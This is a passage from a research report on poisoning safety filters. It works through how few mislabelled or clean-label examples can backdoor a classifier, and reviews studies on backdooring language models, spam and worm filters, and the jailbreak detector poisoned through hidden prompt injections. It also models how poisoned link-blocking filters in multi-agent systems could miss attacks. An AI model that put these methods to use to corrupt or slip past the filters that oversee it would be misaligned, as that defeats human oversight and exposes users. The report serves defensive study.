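where *η* is the step size, *p* = σ(*s*) is the filter's estimate that the message is harmful, and *y* is the label. Clean examples have *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0 and leave *w*<sub>2</sub> alone. Now add attacks that contain the order reference and carry the label "harmless". Starting from filter A, the first has *p* = σ(2) = 0.88 and *y* = 0, so it lowers *w*<sub>2</sub> by 0.88*η*. With *η* = 0.1, and with the clean data holding *w*<sub>1</sub> and *b* in place, 29 such examples bring *w*<sub>2</sub> below −2. A typical attack with the order reference then passes. The answer is 29 whether the other examples number 1,000 or 100,000.

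Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved more generally that if clean data leaves some of a linear classifier's features unused, an attacker can train in a backdoor that works on most marked inputs without hurting performance on clean ones. The number of poisoned examples their guarantee requires depends on the model's complexity and the reliability the attacker wants, not on the amount of clean data, so the attack can still succeed as the clean data grows and the poisoned share shrinks toward zero. If the model has enough spare dimensions, a randomly chosen mark will usually work, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the clean data looks like.

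They call a model's room for this "memorization capacity". It is roughly the number of groups of irrelevant inputs that the model can label in any way while keeping its answers on normal inputs. Their framework assumes that the defender picks whichever model fits the training data best. Under that assumption, a model with no memorization capacity can't hold a backdoor.

In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of poisoned examples needed to one. The attacker needs only rough facts, such as the size of the training set, the range of the inputs and the training settings. But the example may have to be enormous. For linear classifiers, the size required by their guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the number of training examples, unless the clean data doesn't extend at all in the direction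 the attacker chooses. Much smaller examples than the guarantee requires were enough on real data sets, including one of spam emails. The researchers didn't study whether a defender could spot such an example. If a filter's text encoder gives every embedding the same length, an attacker couldn't produce an unusually large one.

Real features are rarely as cleanly separated as *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. An encoder turns an order reference into small changes in hundreds of numbers, and ordinary messages affect those numbers too. The trigger can still work if it is rare in ordinary traffic rather than absent from it. Huang and colleagues used a phrase that occurred eight times in ordinary traffic to make their jailbreak classifier miss 73% of harmful queries.

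Tests on simple classifiers show the same contrast as the two worked examples. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested attacks using small pictures of digits and clothing. Flipped labels visibly reduced accuracy. Backdoors worked on 97% to 100% of triggered pictures, but the largest loss of accuracy on clean pictures was 3.3 percentage points, at a poisoning rate of 20%.

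### Correct labels and the wrong rule

Both worked examples used false labels, but careful labelling isn't enough to prevent the problem, because several rules can fit the same correct labels. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule a shortcut if it does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when position no longer indicated the answer.

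They also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from some hospitals and poorly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. Nobody had mislabelled anything in either case. A larger data set doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since the same coincidence may appear throughout it.

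An attacker can deliberately make a word or phrase coincide with one label in the training data. In the purchasing group, a supplier might send dozens of honest brochures containing an unusual slogan. The judge model correctly labels the resulting conversations harmless, and the filter may learn that the slogan means "harmless". The supplier could then put the slogan in a malicious brochure to get it past the filter. To get a competitor blocked, an attacker could plant obvious attacks that mention the competitor's name. The labels would again be correct, but the filter might learn to treat the name as a sign of an attack.

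Correct labels make the attacker's job harder. Suppose the attacker puts the order reference in a typical harmless message, with *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0. The linear filter's estimate for this message, *p* = σ(−2) = 0.12, is already close to the correct label, so the first example lowers *w*<sub>2</sub> by only 0.12*η*, and later examples lower it by even less. Under the same assumptions as before, the attacker would need about 490 of these examples to bring *w*<sub>2</sub> below −2, compared with 29 mislabelled ones.

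*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) tested attacks that use correctly labelled examples, with a writing style as the trigger. On a hate-speech data set, the success rate rose from zero with 0.5% of the examples poisoned to 60% with 10% poisoned. On film reviews, it was close to 100% with just 1% or 2% poisoned, so the difficulty of such an attack seems to depend heavily on the task. Accuracy on clean text stayed near 90% throughout.

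Neural networks tend to rely more on features that are easy to learn than on features that carry the meaning, as *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) notes. A fixed phrase is much easier to learn than the many ways of writing a malicious instruction. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that models generally learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, and that most of the examples with the lowest loss after training are poisoned, though some clean examples have equally low losses.

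### When the share matters and when the number does

In the first worked example, the attacker needed ten times as many poisoned examples when there was ten times as much clean data. In the second, the extra clean data didn't change the number needed. So an attack's success depends on the poisoning rate when clean examples oppose what the poisoned ones teach, and otherwise on the absolute number of poisoned examples.

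A common training setting can move the second filter from one case to the other. Many training methods shrink every weight slightly at each step, which discourages a model from relying on features it doesn't need. Every clean example then pulls *w*<sub>2</sub> back towards zero. If *λ* is the strength of the shrinkage and *π* is the poisoning rate, *w*<sub>2</sub> settles where the two pulls balance:

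*π* · σ(2 + *w*<sub>2</sub>) = *λ* · |*w*<sub>2</sub>|

To hold *w*<sub>2</sub> at −2, the attacker needs to poison a fraction *π* = 4*λ* of the training examples. With *λ* = 0.001, that is 0.4%, or 40 examples in a training set of 10,000 and 400 in one of 100,000.

A stronger trigger can make up for a lower poisoning rate, *π*. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives this trade-off for a single artificial neuron trained on idealised data. The trigger's strength, *α*, is how far it moves an input. In a linear model, the poisoned examples tilt the boundary by an amount proportional to *πα*. The trigger then moves an input by *α* along the tilted direction, so the effect depends on *πα*². An attacker with a hundredth of the poisoned examples therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same effect. If the neuron can also adapt a feature to the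 data, the effect depends on *πα*⁴, and the trigger has to be only about three times as strong. In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs barely changes when *π* is small. In the paper's experiments with neural networks on small image collections, feature learning also reduced the required strength. A defender who uses a linear model to estimate the risk to a neural network could therefore underestimate it.

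The amount of clean data may matter more to a defender who trains with poisoning in mind. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most data-efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to get a particular case right, any defence with *N* training examples can tolerate at most on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned ones. Ignoring constant factors, a case that takes 20 examples to learn would have a limit of 50 poisoned examples in a training set of 1,000 and 500 in one of 10,000. This limit is a conjecture, and ordinary training may tolerate far fewer poisoned examples.

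The effect of poisoning depends partly on which examples the attacker chooses, not only on their number or their share of the training data. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and changed only which examples it took from a common pool. The backdoor's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. A defender who tests a filter with randomly chosen poisoned examples may therefore underestimate a careful attacker.

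### The evidence for a near-constant count

Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a backdoor in an experiment designed to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. To vary the amount of data without changing the model's size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

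One hundred poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 or 500 were enough for every model size, and the attack worked about equally well across sizes. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

In a second set of experiments, closer to a safety filter, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger phrase. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In a separate test, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three training set sizes. Based on curves fitted to the results, they estimate that the hundredfold increase in data adds about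 three poisoned examples to the number required for Llama and five for GPT-3.5-turbo, but they caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made a bigger difference. When they cut it to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for the German backdoor rose from 20 to 90. The linear filter behaves similarly, since each poisoned example moves *w*<sub>2</sub> less when the steps are smaller. When they put all the poisoned examples first and followed them with a long run of clean fine-tuning, Llama's backdoor almost disappeared. The linear filter doesn't predict this, because without shrinkage, clean examples would never undo *w*<sub>2</sub>. A language model uses the same parameters for many purposes, so further training can disturb them.

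The Llama experiment is limited as evidence about filters because it doesn't show whether training on many more correctly handled attacks would make the backdoor harder to plant. The number of correctly refused harmful requests always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so nearly all the added clean data consisted of harmless requests.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data in 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. It also found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor took hold, but none did with fewer than 750. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often misbehaved without the trigger. The threshold evidently differs between tasks and training methods, so 250 is not a general constant.

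Souly and colleagues tested only large language models, and a small graph model could take more or fewer bad examples to poison. Operators may train an edge-masking model on a small dataset many times, as FGLGuard's operators did over 40 rounds, so each bad example can affect the model repeatedly. On the other hand, if the model's text encoder is fixed, an attacker can use only the features it already produces, and a small network on top may have less spare capacity for a backdoor.

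The sizes of the training sets also make the comparison awkward. If 250 of the 800 staged discussions used to train G-Safeguard were bad, the poisoning rate would be 31%, far above the tiny fractions in the language-model experiments. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 23 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 90%, but they were 4.2% of a small fine-tuning set. To find out whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters for an edge-masking model, researchers would have to train it on, say, 800 and then 8,000 recordings with the same number of poisoned ones in each.

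## What has happened when safety filters were poisoned?

Researchers have been poisoning other kinds of safety filter since at least 2006. They started with spam filters and network filters, which operators had to retrain often because spammers and worm writers kept changing their methods. More recently they have poisoned language models that detect jailbreaks or sort security alerts. There are also a few reports of attackers trying to poison filters in everyday use, but the evidence for these is much weaker than for the experiments.

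### A spam filter that learned the wrong words

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, poisoned SpamBayes, an open-source email filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns by counting. For each word *w*, it compares how often the word occurs in spam with how often it occurs in legitimate mail:

*P*(*w*) = *N*<sub>H</sub> · *N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) / ( *N*<sub>H</sub> · *N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) + *N*<sub>S</sub> · *N*<sub>H</sub>(*w*) )

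*N*<sub>S</sub> and *N*<sub>H</sub> are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and *N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) and *N*<sub>H</sub>(*w*) are how many of each contain the word *w*. A word found mostly in spam scores near 1. The filter combines the scores of the most informative words into one score for the message. By default, it accepts messages that score up to 0.15 and marks those above 0.9 as spam and the rest as "unsure".

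Nelson and colleagues assumed a fairly weak attacker, who could write the body of an email but not its headers or its training label. The attacker filled emails with words that people use in legitimate mail, and every one of these emails entered the training set correctly labeled as spam.

This works because the added emails change a rare word's score far more than a common word's. Suppose the training set has 5,000 emails of each kind, and a word occurs in 500 legitimate emails and 50 spam emails. The formula gives it a score of 0.09. If the attacker adds 101 emails containing the word, the score rises to 0.23, so the word still counts as evidence that a message is legitimate. A rarer word, found in 20 legitimate emails and two spam emails, also starts at 0.09, but the same attack raises its score to 0.83. (These figures ignore a slight adjustment SpamBayes makes to each score, towards a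 neutral value.) Rare words, such as product names, are often what make a message recognisable.

In the experiment, the SpamBayes filter trained on 10,000 emails from a public collection, half of them spam. The researchers added 101 attack emails, each containing 90,000 words common in internet newsgroups. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, which they considered enough to make it unusable. It handled spam about as well as before.

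The attack was larger than the poisoning rate of 1% of messages suggests, because the attack emails were very long. At a rate of 2%, they contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original collection, so the attacker had written about 86% of the text that the filter learned from. Anyone who checked the length of the emails would have noticed the attack. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this and say that an attack with fewer words would probably be harder to detect.

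Their second attack needs less text because it only has to block one message. Their example is close to the purchasing case. A contractor wants to stop a customer from receiving competing bids, so it sends the customer spam that mentions the competitors' names, products and employees. They tested the attack on 20 legitimate emails, starting from a clean inbox of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in a target changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets. (The paper gives 300 emails as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

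Nelson and colleagues also tried two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each email before the filter learns from it. It trains one small filter with the email and one without, compares their mistakes on 50 other messages, and discards the email if it adds too many mistakes. In a preliminary test, this caught every email from the first attack and wrongly discarded none of 120 ordinary spam emails. It couldn't distinguish the targeted attack from ordinary spam, because the targeted message had not arrived yet and so couldn't be among the 50.

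The second defence recalculates the thresholds from the training data, since an attack that raises all the scores might not change their order. With this defence, the filter never classified legitimate mail as spam. But even with 1% poisoning, it marked almost all the real spam "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

### A learned rule that blocks network traffic

Two years before the SpamBayes study, *Paragraph*, by Newsome, Karp and Song, examined Polygraph, a filter that decides which traffic may reach a computer. This job is closer to an edge-masking model's than spam filtering is. Polygraph was designed to stop worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. It compares captured copies of a worm with ordinary traffic and produces a rule, called a signature, for blocking further copies. One version finds the strings of bytes that occur in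 every captured copy and blocks any traffic that contains all of them.

The worm's author can exploit this by adding strings that do nothing. If they appear in all the captured copies, they become part of the signature, and a later copy that lacks even one of them gets through. Every training example really is a copy of the worm, so better labelling wouldn't help.

In one variant, each copy contains each of *α* useless strings with probability *p*. After the system has captured *s* copies, about *αp*<sup>s</sup> of the strings have turned up in all of them and are part of the signature. A new copy escapes unless it happens to contain all of these, so the expected share of missed threats is

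1 − *p*<sup>(*αp*<sup>s</sup>)</sup>

With *α* = 400 and *p* = 0.995, the filter misses about 70% of new copies after learning from 100 copies, and about 15% after learning from 500. Newsome and colleagues implemented the attack using a real software exploit and measured error rates that matched the formula.

They then modelled how far such a worm could spread among a million vulnerable computers. They assumed that Polygraph monitored 1,000 internet addresses and that each new signature reached everyone instantly. In the model, if five captured copies were enough for a correct signature, the worm would infect about 5,000 computers, or 0.5%. Its author could raise this to 330,000, or 33%, by starting with 400 useless strings and dropping one whenever a new signature appeared. Real signatures would take time to distribute, which would help the worm further.

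A second attack produces false blocks. Another version of Polygraph gives each string a weight and blocks traffic whose total score is above a threshold. The attacker picks a kind of legitimate request that makes up a small part of normal traffic, perhaps 5%, and puts some of its typical strings in each copy of the worm. Polygraph then treats those strings as signs of the worm. Because a legitimate request contains all of the strings and each copy of the worm contains only some, the request can score higher than the worm.

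No threshold then catches any copy of the worm without also blocking those legitimate requests, and capturing more copies doesn't help. Polygraph, like FGLGuard, chooses its threshold by setting a limit on false blocks, so that limit determines whether the filter blocks the requests or misses the worm. Newsome and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this to block a chosen kind of legitimate traffic.

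Polygraph's designers had suggested training on ordinary traffic recorded before an attacker could have known which weakness the worm would exploit. Newsome and colleagues reply that a patient attacker could plant the misleading strings in ordinary traffic first and find a weakness later. The learner's design also matters, though. Hamsa, a similar system that stops adding strings once a signature causes few enough false blocks, missed 5% of new copies of the worm in the setting where Polygraph missed 70%.

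### Attempts on filters in use

The clearest account of an attempt to poison a filter outside the laboratory comes from Google. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) says that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

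Bursztein led Google's anti-abuse research team, so he was in a good position to know. But he doesn't say how many false reports the groups sent, how Google identified them or whether the filter's decisions changed. The case is good evidence that attackers try to poison safety filters, but not that they succeed. Securelist, run by the security company Kaspersky, also cites the attacks on Google's filter, but apparently as a known example rather than something it observed itself.

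*The War Against Spam*, an older Google paper by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, helps explain why spammers would file false "Not Spam" reports. It says that clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" affect each sender's reputation and help train new filtering rules, and that many users rarely check their spam folder for legitimate mail. Honest "Not Spam" reports must therefore be scarce, so few would offset a flood of false ones in the training data. However, according to Bursztein, Gmail combines several classifiers with a reputation system, so an attacker who skewed one classifier might not change the final decision.

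Bursztein also describes the reverse tactic, in which attackers report good content as abusive to harm a competitor or take revenge. In his main example, a campaign of one-star ratings against the CNN app affected a ranking. The example doesn't show that anyone has used false reports to train a safety filter to block a competitor.

The other incident involves VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus products to check. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the incident as a case of poisoning. Someone took a sample of a common ransomware family, used a tool to generate many altered versions and uploaded them. Several antivirus vendors began to classify the files as members of that family, although most of them wouldn't run. According to ATLAS, the altered files had poisoned the data used to train machine-learning models to recognise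 the family.

All the published accounts appear to go back to one team. *added VirusTotal case-study*, an early version of the entry, names Christiaan Beek of McAfee as the person who reported the incident. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, adds that all the samples had the same compile time, which suggests a single origin, but it classes its record as an ATLAS case study. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* repeats the story and lists the attacker as unknown.

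The evidence that someone uploaded the altered files is stronger than the evidence that the files poisoned a model. An antivirus product could have recognised the altered files by their resemblance to the original, without learning from them. Labelling a broken copy of ransomware as ransomware is also a mild error. To show that the uploads had damaged a filter, investigators would need to find harmless programs that it began to block or real ransomware that it began to miss, and the ATLAS entry reports neither.

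ATLAS has a better-known case of successful poisoning, but the target was a chatbot. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's Tay to repeat abusive language, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. The damage was easy to see because Tay posted in public.

### A jailbreak detector that blocked law questions

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Rapid Poison*, which attacks Rapid Response, a method for keeping a jailbreak detector up to date. When a new jailbreak gets past the detector, a language model writes several variants of it, and the operator retrains the detector on them. The detector can then learn a new kind of attack from a handful of examples. According to Huang and colleagues, Anthropic uses the method in its ASL-3 safeguards.

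The attacker in this study can only submit jailbreaks, not edit labels or the harmless training examples, and the operator collects only jailbreaks that work. Huang and colleagues hid instructions in some of the submissions, aimed at the language model that writes variants of the collected jailbreaks. The instructions made the model write ordinary questions on a subject of the attacker's choice instead of more jailbreaks. The pipeline labelled these questions as jailbreaks because it labels everything the model writes that way.

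The detector was Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta with 12 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini models wrote the variants. The training set had 6,000 examples, half of them generated jailbreaks and half harmless queries from real users. Each report yields about three variants, so 18 corrupted reports were enough for a poisoning rate of about 1%. Even that is an upper bound, since the hidden instructions didn't always work. (The paper's impact statement says a single input can become hundreds of poisoned examples, which doesn't fit the average of three in the experiments.)

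In one set of tests, the researchers chose five subjects from a collection of exam questions and poisoned a separate detector for each. The retrained detectors blocked these shares of harmless questions on their target subjects:

| Target subject | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|
| Professional law | 98% |
| Econometrics | 96% |
| International law | 75% |
| Machine learning | 73% |
| High school biology | 47% |

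The poisoned detectors blocked an average of 77.8% of questions on the targeted subjects and 4.7% on the others. Detectors trained without poisoning blocked almost none of these questions. The attack's precision varied by subject, and the detector poisoned against econometrics also blocked many questions on related subjects such as machine learning. Block rates on the targeted subjects ranged from 47% to 98%, so the poisoning rate alone is a poor guide to how much damage an attack will do.

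The researchers could also target a format. After poisoning aimed at JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, the detector blocked every harmless exam question written in JSON and about 1% of those in plain text. It also blocked 98% of JSON questions from a second exam collection that was not used in the poisoning, so it had evidently learned to react to the format rather than the subject. In another test, the detector blocked every harmless request from a collection of programming tasks but no general queries.

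Their results for ordinary queries as a whole are harder to interpret. The paper's summary gives the 88% mentioned earlier for 1% poisoning, but the caption to its chart of four query collections gives 39–50% for 5% poisoning. Either rate would make a detector unusable. Unpoisoned detectors blocked only 0.8–3.2% of the same queries.

The same pipeline, at the same poisoning rate, also produced the missed jailbreaks described earlier.

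Huang and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, another language model screens each report for hidden instructions before the pipeline uses it. The screening model missed 10.3% of corrupted reports and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. Its miss rate varied by type of attack, reaching 24.1% for the type hardest to detect. At the average rate, about two of the 18 corrupted reports would get through. To get 18 through, an attacker would have to submit about 175, or about 75 of the type hardest to detect. That many would be difficult to hide among the few hundred reports in the experiment, but a larger service might receive enough reports to conceal them.

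Screening also discards some clean reports, which describe real jailbreaks that the detector needs to learn. Cleaning the flagged reports instead of discarding them didn't work well. It deleted everything in 35% of the corrupted reports that the model caught, and left traces of the attack in 56%.

The second defence replaces the model that writes the variants. Huang and colleagues used Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection, and repeated the attack on professional law. The false-block rate fell from 98% to 0% because the model did not follow the hidden instructions and kept writing jailbreaks. The test covered only one subject and one way of writing the instructions.

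The researchers warn that their attacks were static. They wrote the hidden instructions in advance and didn't adjust them to get past either defence. Other researchers have already broken SecAlign and various detectors with attacks that adapt. So the 10.3% and the 0% are best read as results against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence or doesn't respond to it. Huang and colleagues expect automated attacks to eventually be able to hijack any model that writes the variants. They haven't demonstrated this, but their poisoning results show what would happen if an attack succeeded.

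### Language models that sort security alerts

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, poisoned a language model that filters an organisation's security alerts. Security software can produce thousands of alerts, most of them false alarms, so some teams use a language model to decide which ones a person should look at. In the paper's scenario, a team downloads a fine-tuned model because it does better on a benchmark than its current one. Whoever fine-tuned the model trained it to dismiss every alert about a user called Alice.

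The researchers created 1,000 artificial alerts, 850 harmless and 150 malicious. Each named a user and described a suspicious process on a computer. They also created 200 malicious alerts about a user named Alice and labelled them all harmless. They added 100 of these to the original 1,000 to make the poisoned data set, and kept the other 100 as a test. The mislabelled alerts made up 9% of the poisoned data set, a far higher rate than in *Rapid Poison*, and this attacker also controls the labels. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion).

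| Training | Llama accuracy | Llama: Alice's alerts dismissed | Qwen accuracy | Qwen: Alice's alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Clean data | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

Both poisoned models dismissed every malicious alert about Alice, but they were more than four times as accurate as the models without fine-tuning. Karlsen and Eilertsen interpret this as a hidden backdoor in a model that otherwise looks like an improvement.

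But the numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that the untuned Qwen model called every alert malicious and both poisoned models called every alert harmless. Each poisoned model would then be right about exactly the alerts the untuned model got wrong, so their accuracies would add up to 100%. The untuned model scored 17.3% and dismissed none of Alice's alerts, as it would if it called everything malicious. Both poisoned models scored exactly 82.7%, which brings the total to 100%.

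The poisoned models may therefore have called every alert harmless. If so, they had stopped working as filters rather than learned a special rule about Alice. This is an inference from the totals, since Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how the poisoned models treated malicious alerts about other users. Testing the models on a few dozen such alerts would settle the question.

The comparison with untuned models also makes the poisoned ones look better than they were. Most alerts were harmless, so a rule that dismissed every alert would score more than 80%. A team that had also fine-tuned Llama on clean data would have seen it score 96% and might have wondered why the downloaded model did so much worse. The Qwen results are weaker still as evidence of poisoning, because Qwen dismissed 71% of the alerts about Alice even after training on clean data.

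Karlsen and Eilertsen present the study as an early investigation and acknowledge that their alerts were much simpler and more uniform than real security logs. The study shows that a model can fail completely on one group of alerts while its overall accuracy stays above 80%, but it doesn't establish that their method can produce a narrow backdoor in a filter that otherwise works.

### How similar are these filters to an edge-masking model?

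SpamBayes, Polygraph and Rapid Response all learn from material written by the people they are meant to stop. An edge-masking model does too if its operator retrains it on deployment records. In the attacks on all three systems, the attacker supplied only the content, and the defender labelled it. The supplier whose brochure ends up in the deployment records is in a similar position to those attackers.

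Automatic processing can also multiply a bad example. Rapid Response turned each corrupted report into about three training examples, and FGLGuard copies a wrong label to every agent in an episode.

The inputs are less alike. SpamBayes and Polygraph treat each word or string as a separate feature, so attackers could change the score of one word at a time. An attacker has no such direct control over an edge-masking model that works from embeddings. Llama Guard is closer to such a model because it also responds to meaning, but it is a large language model that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on the poisoned text itself. FGLGuard and BlindGuard keep their text encoders fixed, so an attack that works on one design may well fail on the other.

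The attacker may also have less control over what an edge-masking model learns from. A spammer writes the whole body of an email, but a supplier writes only the brochure, which the agents then quote, summarise or argue about. The model scores each agent partly on what its neighbours have said. The attacker's wording might be lost in that process, or it might spread to several agents and appear in more of the training data than the attacker could have written directly.

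An early mistake by an edge-masking model could also change the evidence for every later decision. When the model cuts an agent's links, the other agents write their next messages without that agent's information, and the model then scores those messages. If SpamBayes misfiles an email, the recipient can still find it in a folder, and the next email arrives as usual. Researchers tested SpamBayes, Llama Guard and the alert models on separate items, so the reported error rates don't include any such effect.

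## What could poisoning do to a model that blocks links between agents?

No published experiment appears to have poisoned the training data of a model that blocks links between agents. *When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger* (2026) comes close, but its backdoors are in the agents. G-Safeguard is one of the defences in that paper, and nothing suggests that anyone corrupted the labels it learned from. Predictions about a poisoned link filter are therefore based on how such filters work and on experiments with other graph models, which deal with citations, shoppers or fraud.

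### An error at the hub costs more

Suppose five agents form a star. The hub exchanges messages with four outer agents, which have no direct links to each other, so there are four links into the hub and four out of it. G-Safeguard cuts all the outgoing links of an agent it flags, so the harm from an error depends on the agent's position.

| Misjudged agent | Links lost to a false block (of 8) | Sender–receiver pairs that lose contact (of 20) | Agents that a missed threat can reach directly |
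|---|---|---|---|
| An outer agent | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| The hub | 4 | 16 | 4 |

Each of the five agents can get information to the other four, directly or through the hub, which makes 20 pairs. If the filter falsely blocks the hub, the outer agents can still write to it, but it can't pass anything on, so they lose all contact with each other. A false block on an outer agent stops only that agent's messages. A missed threat at the hub can reach all four outer agents at once. A threat missed at an outer agent reaches the hub first and goes further only if the hub repeats it, which gives the filter a second chance to catch it.

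A filter's average error rate doesn't show which agents it wrongly blocks. Suppose a hub is linked to four outer agents. If the filter wrongly blocks each of the five agents in 5% of rounds, it cuts an average of 0.4 links per round. If poisoning moves all of those errors to the hub, the filter wrongly blocks the hub in 25% of rounds and the outer agents in none. The average error rate is still 5%, but the filter now cuts an average of one link per round, two and a half times as many.

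Isolating an agent can prevent the others from finishing their task, even when the filter correctly flagged that agent. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) tested filters on HotPotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from several documents. Five agents each did one step, such as finding documents or writing the final answer. Task completion fell from 0.96 to 0.68 with G-Safeguard and to 0.66 with BlindGuard, because the remaining agents depended on the one that the filter had removed. The paper proposes a competing method, which corrects agents instead of isolating them, so an independent test would be more convincing. A filter poisoned to isolate honest agents would presumably do similar damage without stopping any attack.

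The nearest evidence on missed threats comes from an attack on a working system. *GoAgent* (2026) put a malicious prompt into one agent in groups whose links a model had chosen. Accuracy dropped sharply in two earlier designs, and the paper attributes this to errors spreading from agent to agent. Accuracy was still 89.5% in the paper's own design, which compresses the information passed between groups of agents. So the damage from one missed agent probably depends on the rest of the system as well as on the agent's position.

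Errors in the star would affect FGLGuard differently, because it rates each agent by the highest score among that agent and its senders. The hub sends to everyone, so a falsely high score for the hub would block actions by all five agents, while a falsely high score for an outer agent would block only that agent and the hub. Falsely low scores don't spread this way. If the hub's score is falsely low and an outer agent repeats the hub's attack, FGLGuard can still block the outer agent because of that agent's own score. To make FGLGuard miss a threat, an attacker therefore has to lower the scores of the acting agent and of every agent that sends to it.

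### How errors pass between neighbours

A graph model scores an agent partly on its neighbours' messages, so a trigger could work without appearing in the malicious message. The backdoored linear filter from earlier blocked a message if *c* − 2 was 0 or more, where the message's value *c* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − 5*x*<sub>2</sub> combined its urging score with the presence of the order reference. A simple graph version adds half the average value of the messages from the agent's senders:

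*s*<sub>i</sub> = *c*<sub>i</sub> + ½ · (average *c*<sub>j</sub> over the agents *j* that send to *i*) − 2

In the purchasing group, suppose the reader's message is harmless but contains the order reference, so its value is −5. The analyst then writes a typical attack, with a value of 4 and no order reference. Without the reader's influence, the analyst would score 2 and the filter would block it. With that influence, the analyst scores 4 − 2.5 − 2 = −0.5 and the attack passes.

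In the star, the effect depends on which agent mentions the order reference. If one outer agent mentions it and the hub writes the attack, the hub's average also includes three ordinary messages, so the attack scores 4 − 0.625 − 2 = 1.375 and the filter still blocks it. But if the hub mentions the order reference, it is the only sender to each outer agent, so an attack from any of the four scores −0.5 and passes. A model that adds neighbours' values instead of averaging them would miss the attack in both cases. The weights here are invented, and a trained model might give neighbours more or less influence, but the calculation shows why a test that puts the trigger in only one position could miss a backdoor.

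Some filters also have explicit rules that can spread an error about one agent to its neighbours. *INFA-Guard* distinguishes attackers from infected agents, which have picked up an attack from another agent. An infected agent with no suspicious neighbour is implausible, so the system relabels either the agent as harmless or its neighbours as attackers or infected, depending partly on whether the agent's infection score is high and rising. A steady rise in an apparently harmless agent's score can also change its neighbours' labels. If poisoning taught the model to raise one outer agent's infection score every round, the system might treat the hub as an attacker even though the hub's own score was low.

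Training labels can spread in a similar way. FGLGuard copies one label to every agent in an episode, so a label that is correct for the episode can be wrong for some agents. Suppose a supplier sends a crude attack that also mentions a competitor. The reader passes on the attack, while the analyst and the writer discuss the competitor's offer in ordinary terms. The judge correctly labels the episode unsafe, so the filter trains on two ordinary discussions of the competitor labeled unsafe.

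Copying increases the number of bad records but not their share. Yu and colleagues trained on 1,600 Agent-SafetyBench episodes with four agents each. If 16 episodes (1%) were bad, they would produce 64 bad agent records out of 6,400, which is also 1%. The four records from one episode also have much of their content in common, so they probably affect the model less than four unrelated records would.

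### Two rounds of retraining

When a filter wrongly cuts a link, it also changes the conversations that the operator may use to train the next filter. Nobody seems to have measured this feedback loop in a link-blocking model, so the following example is an inference and uses invented numbers.

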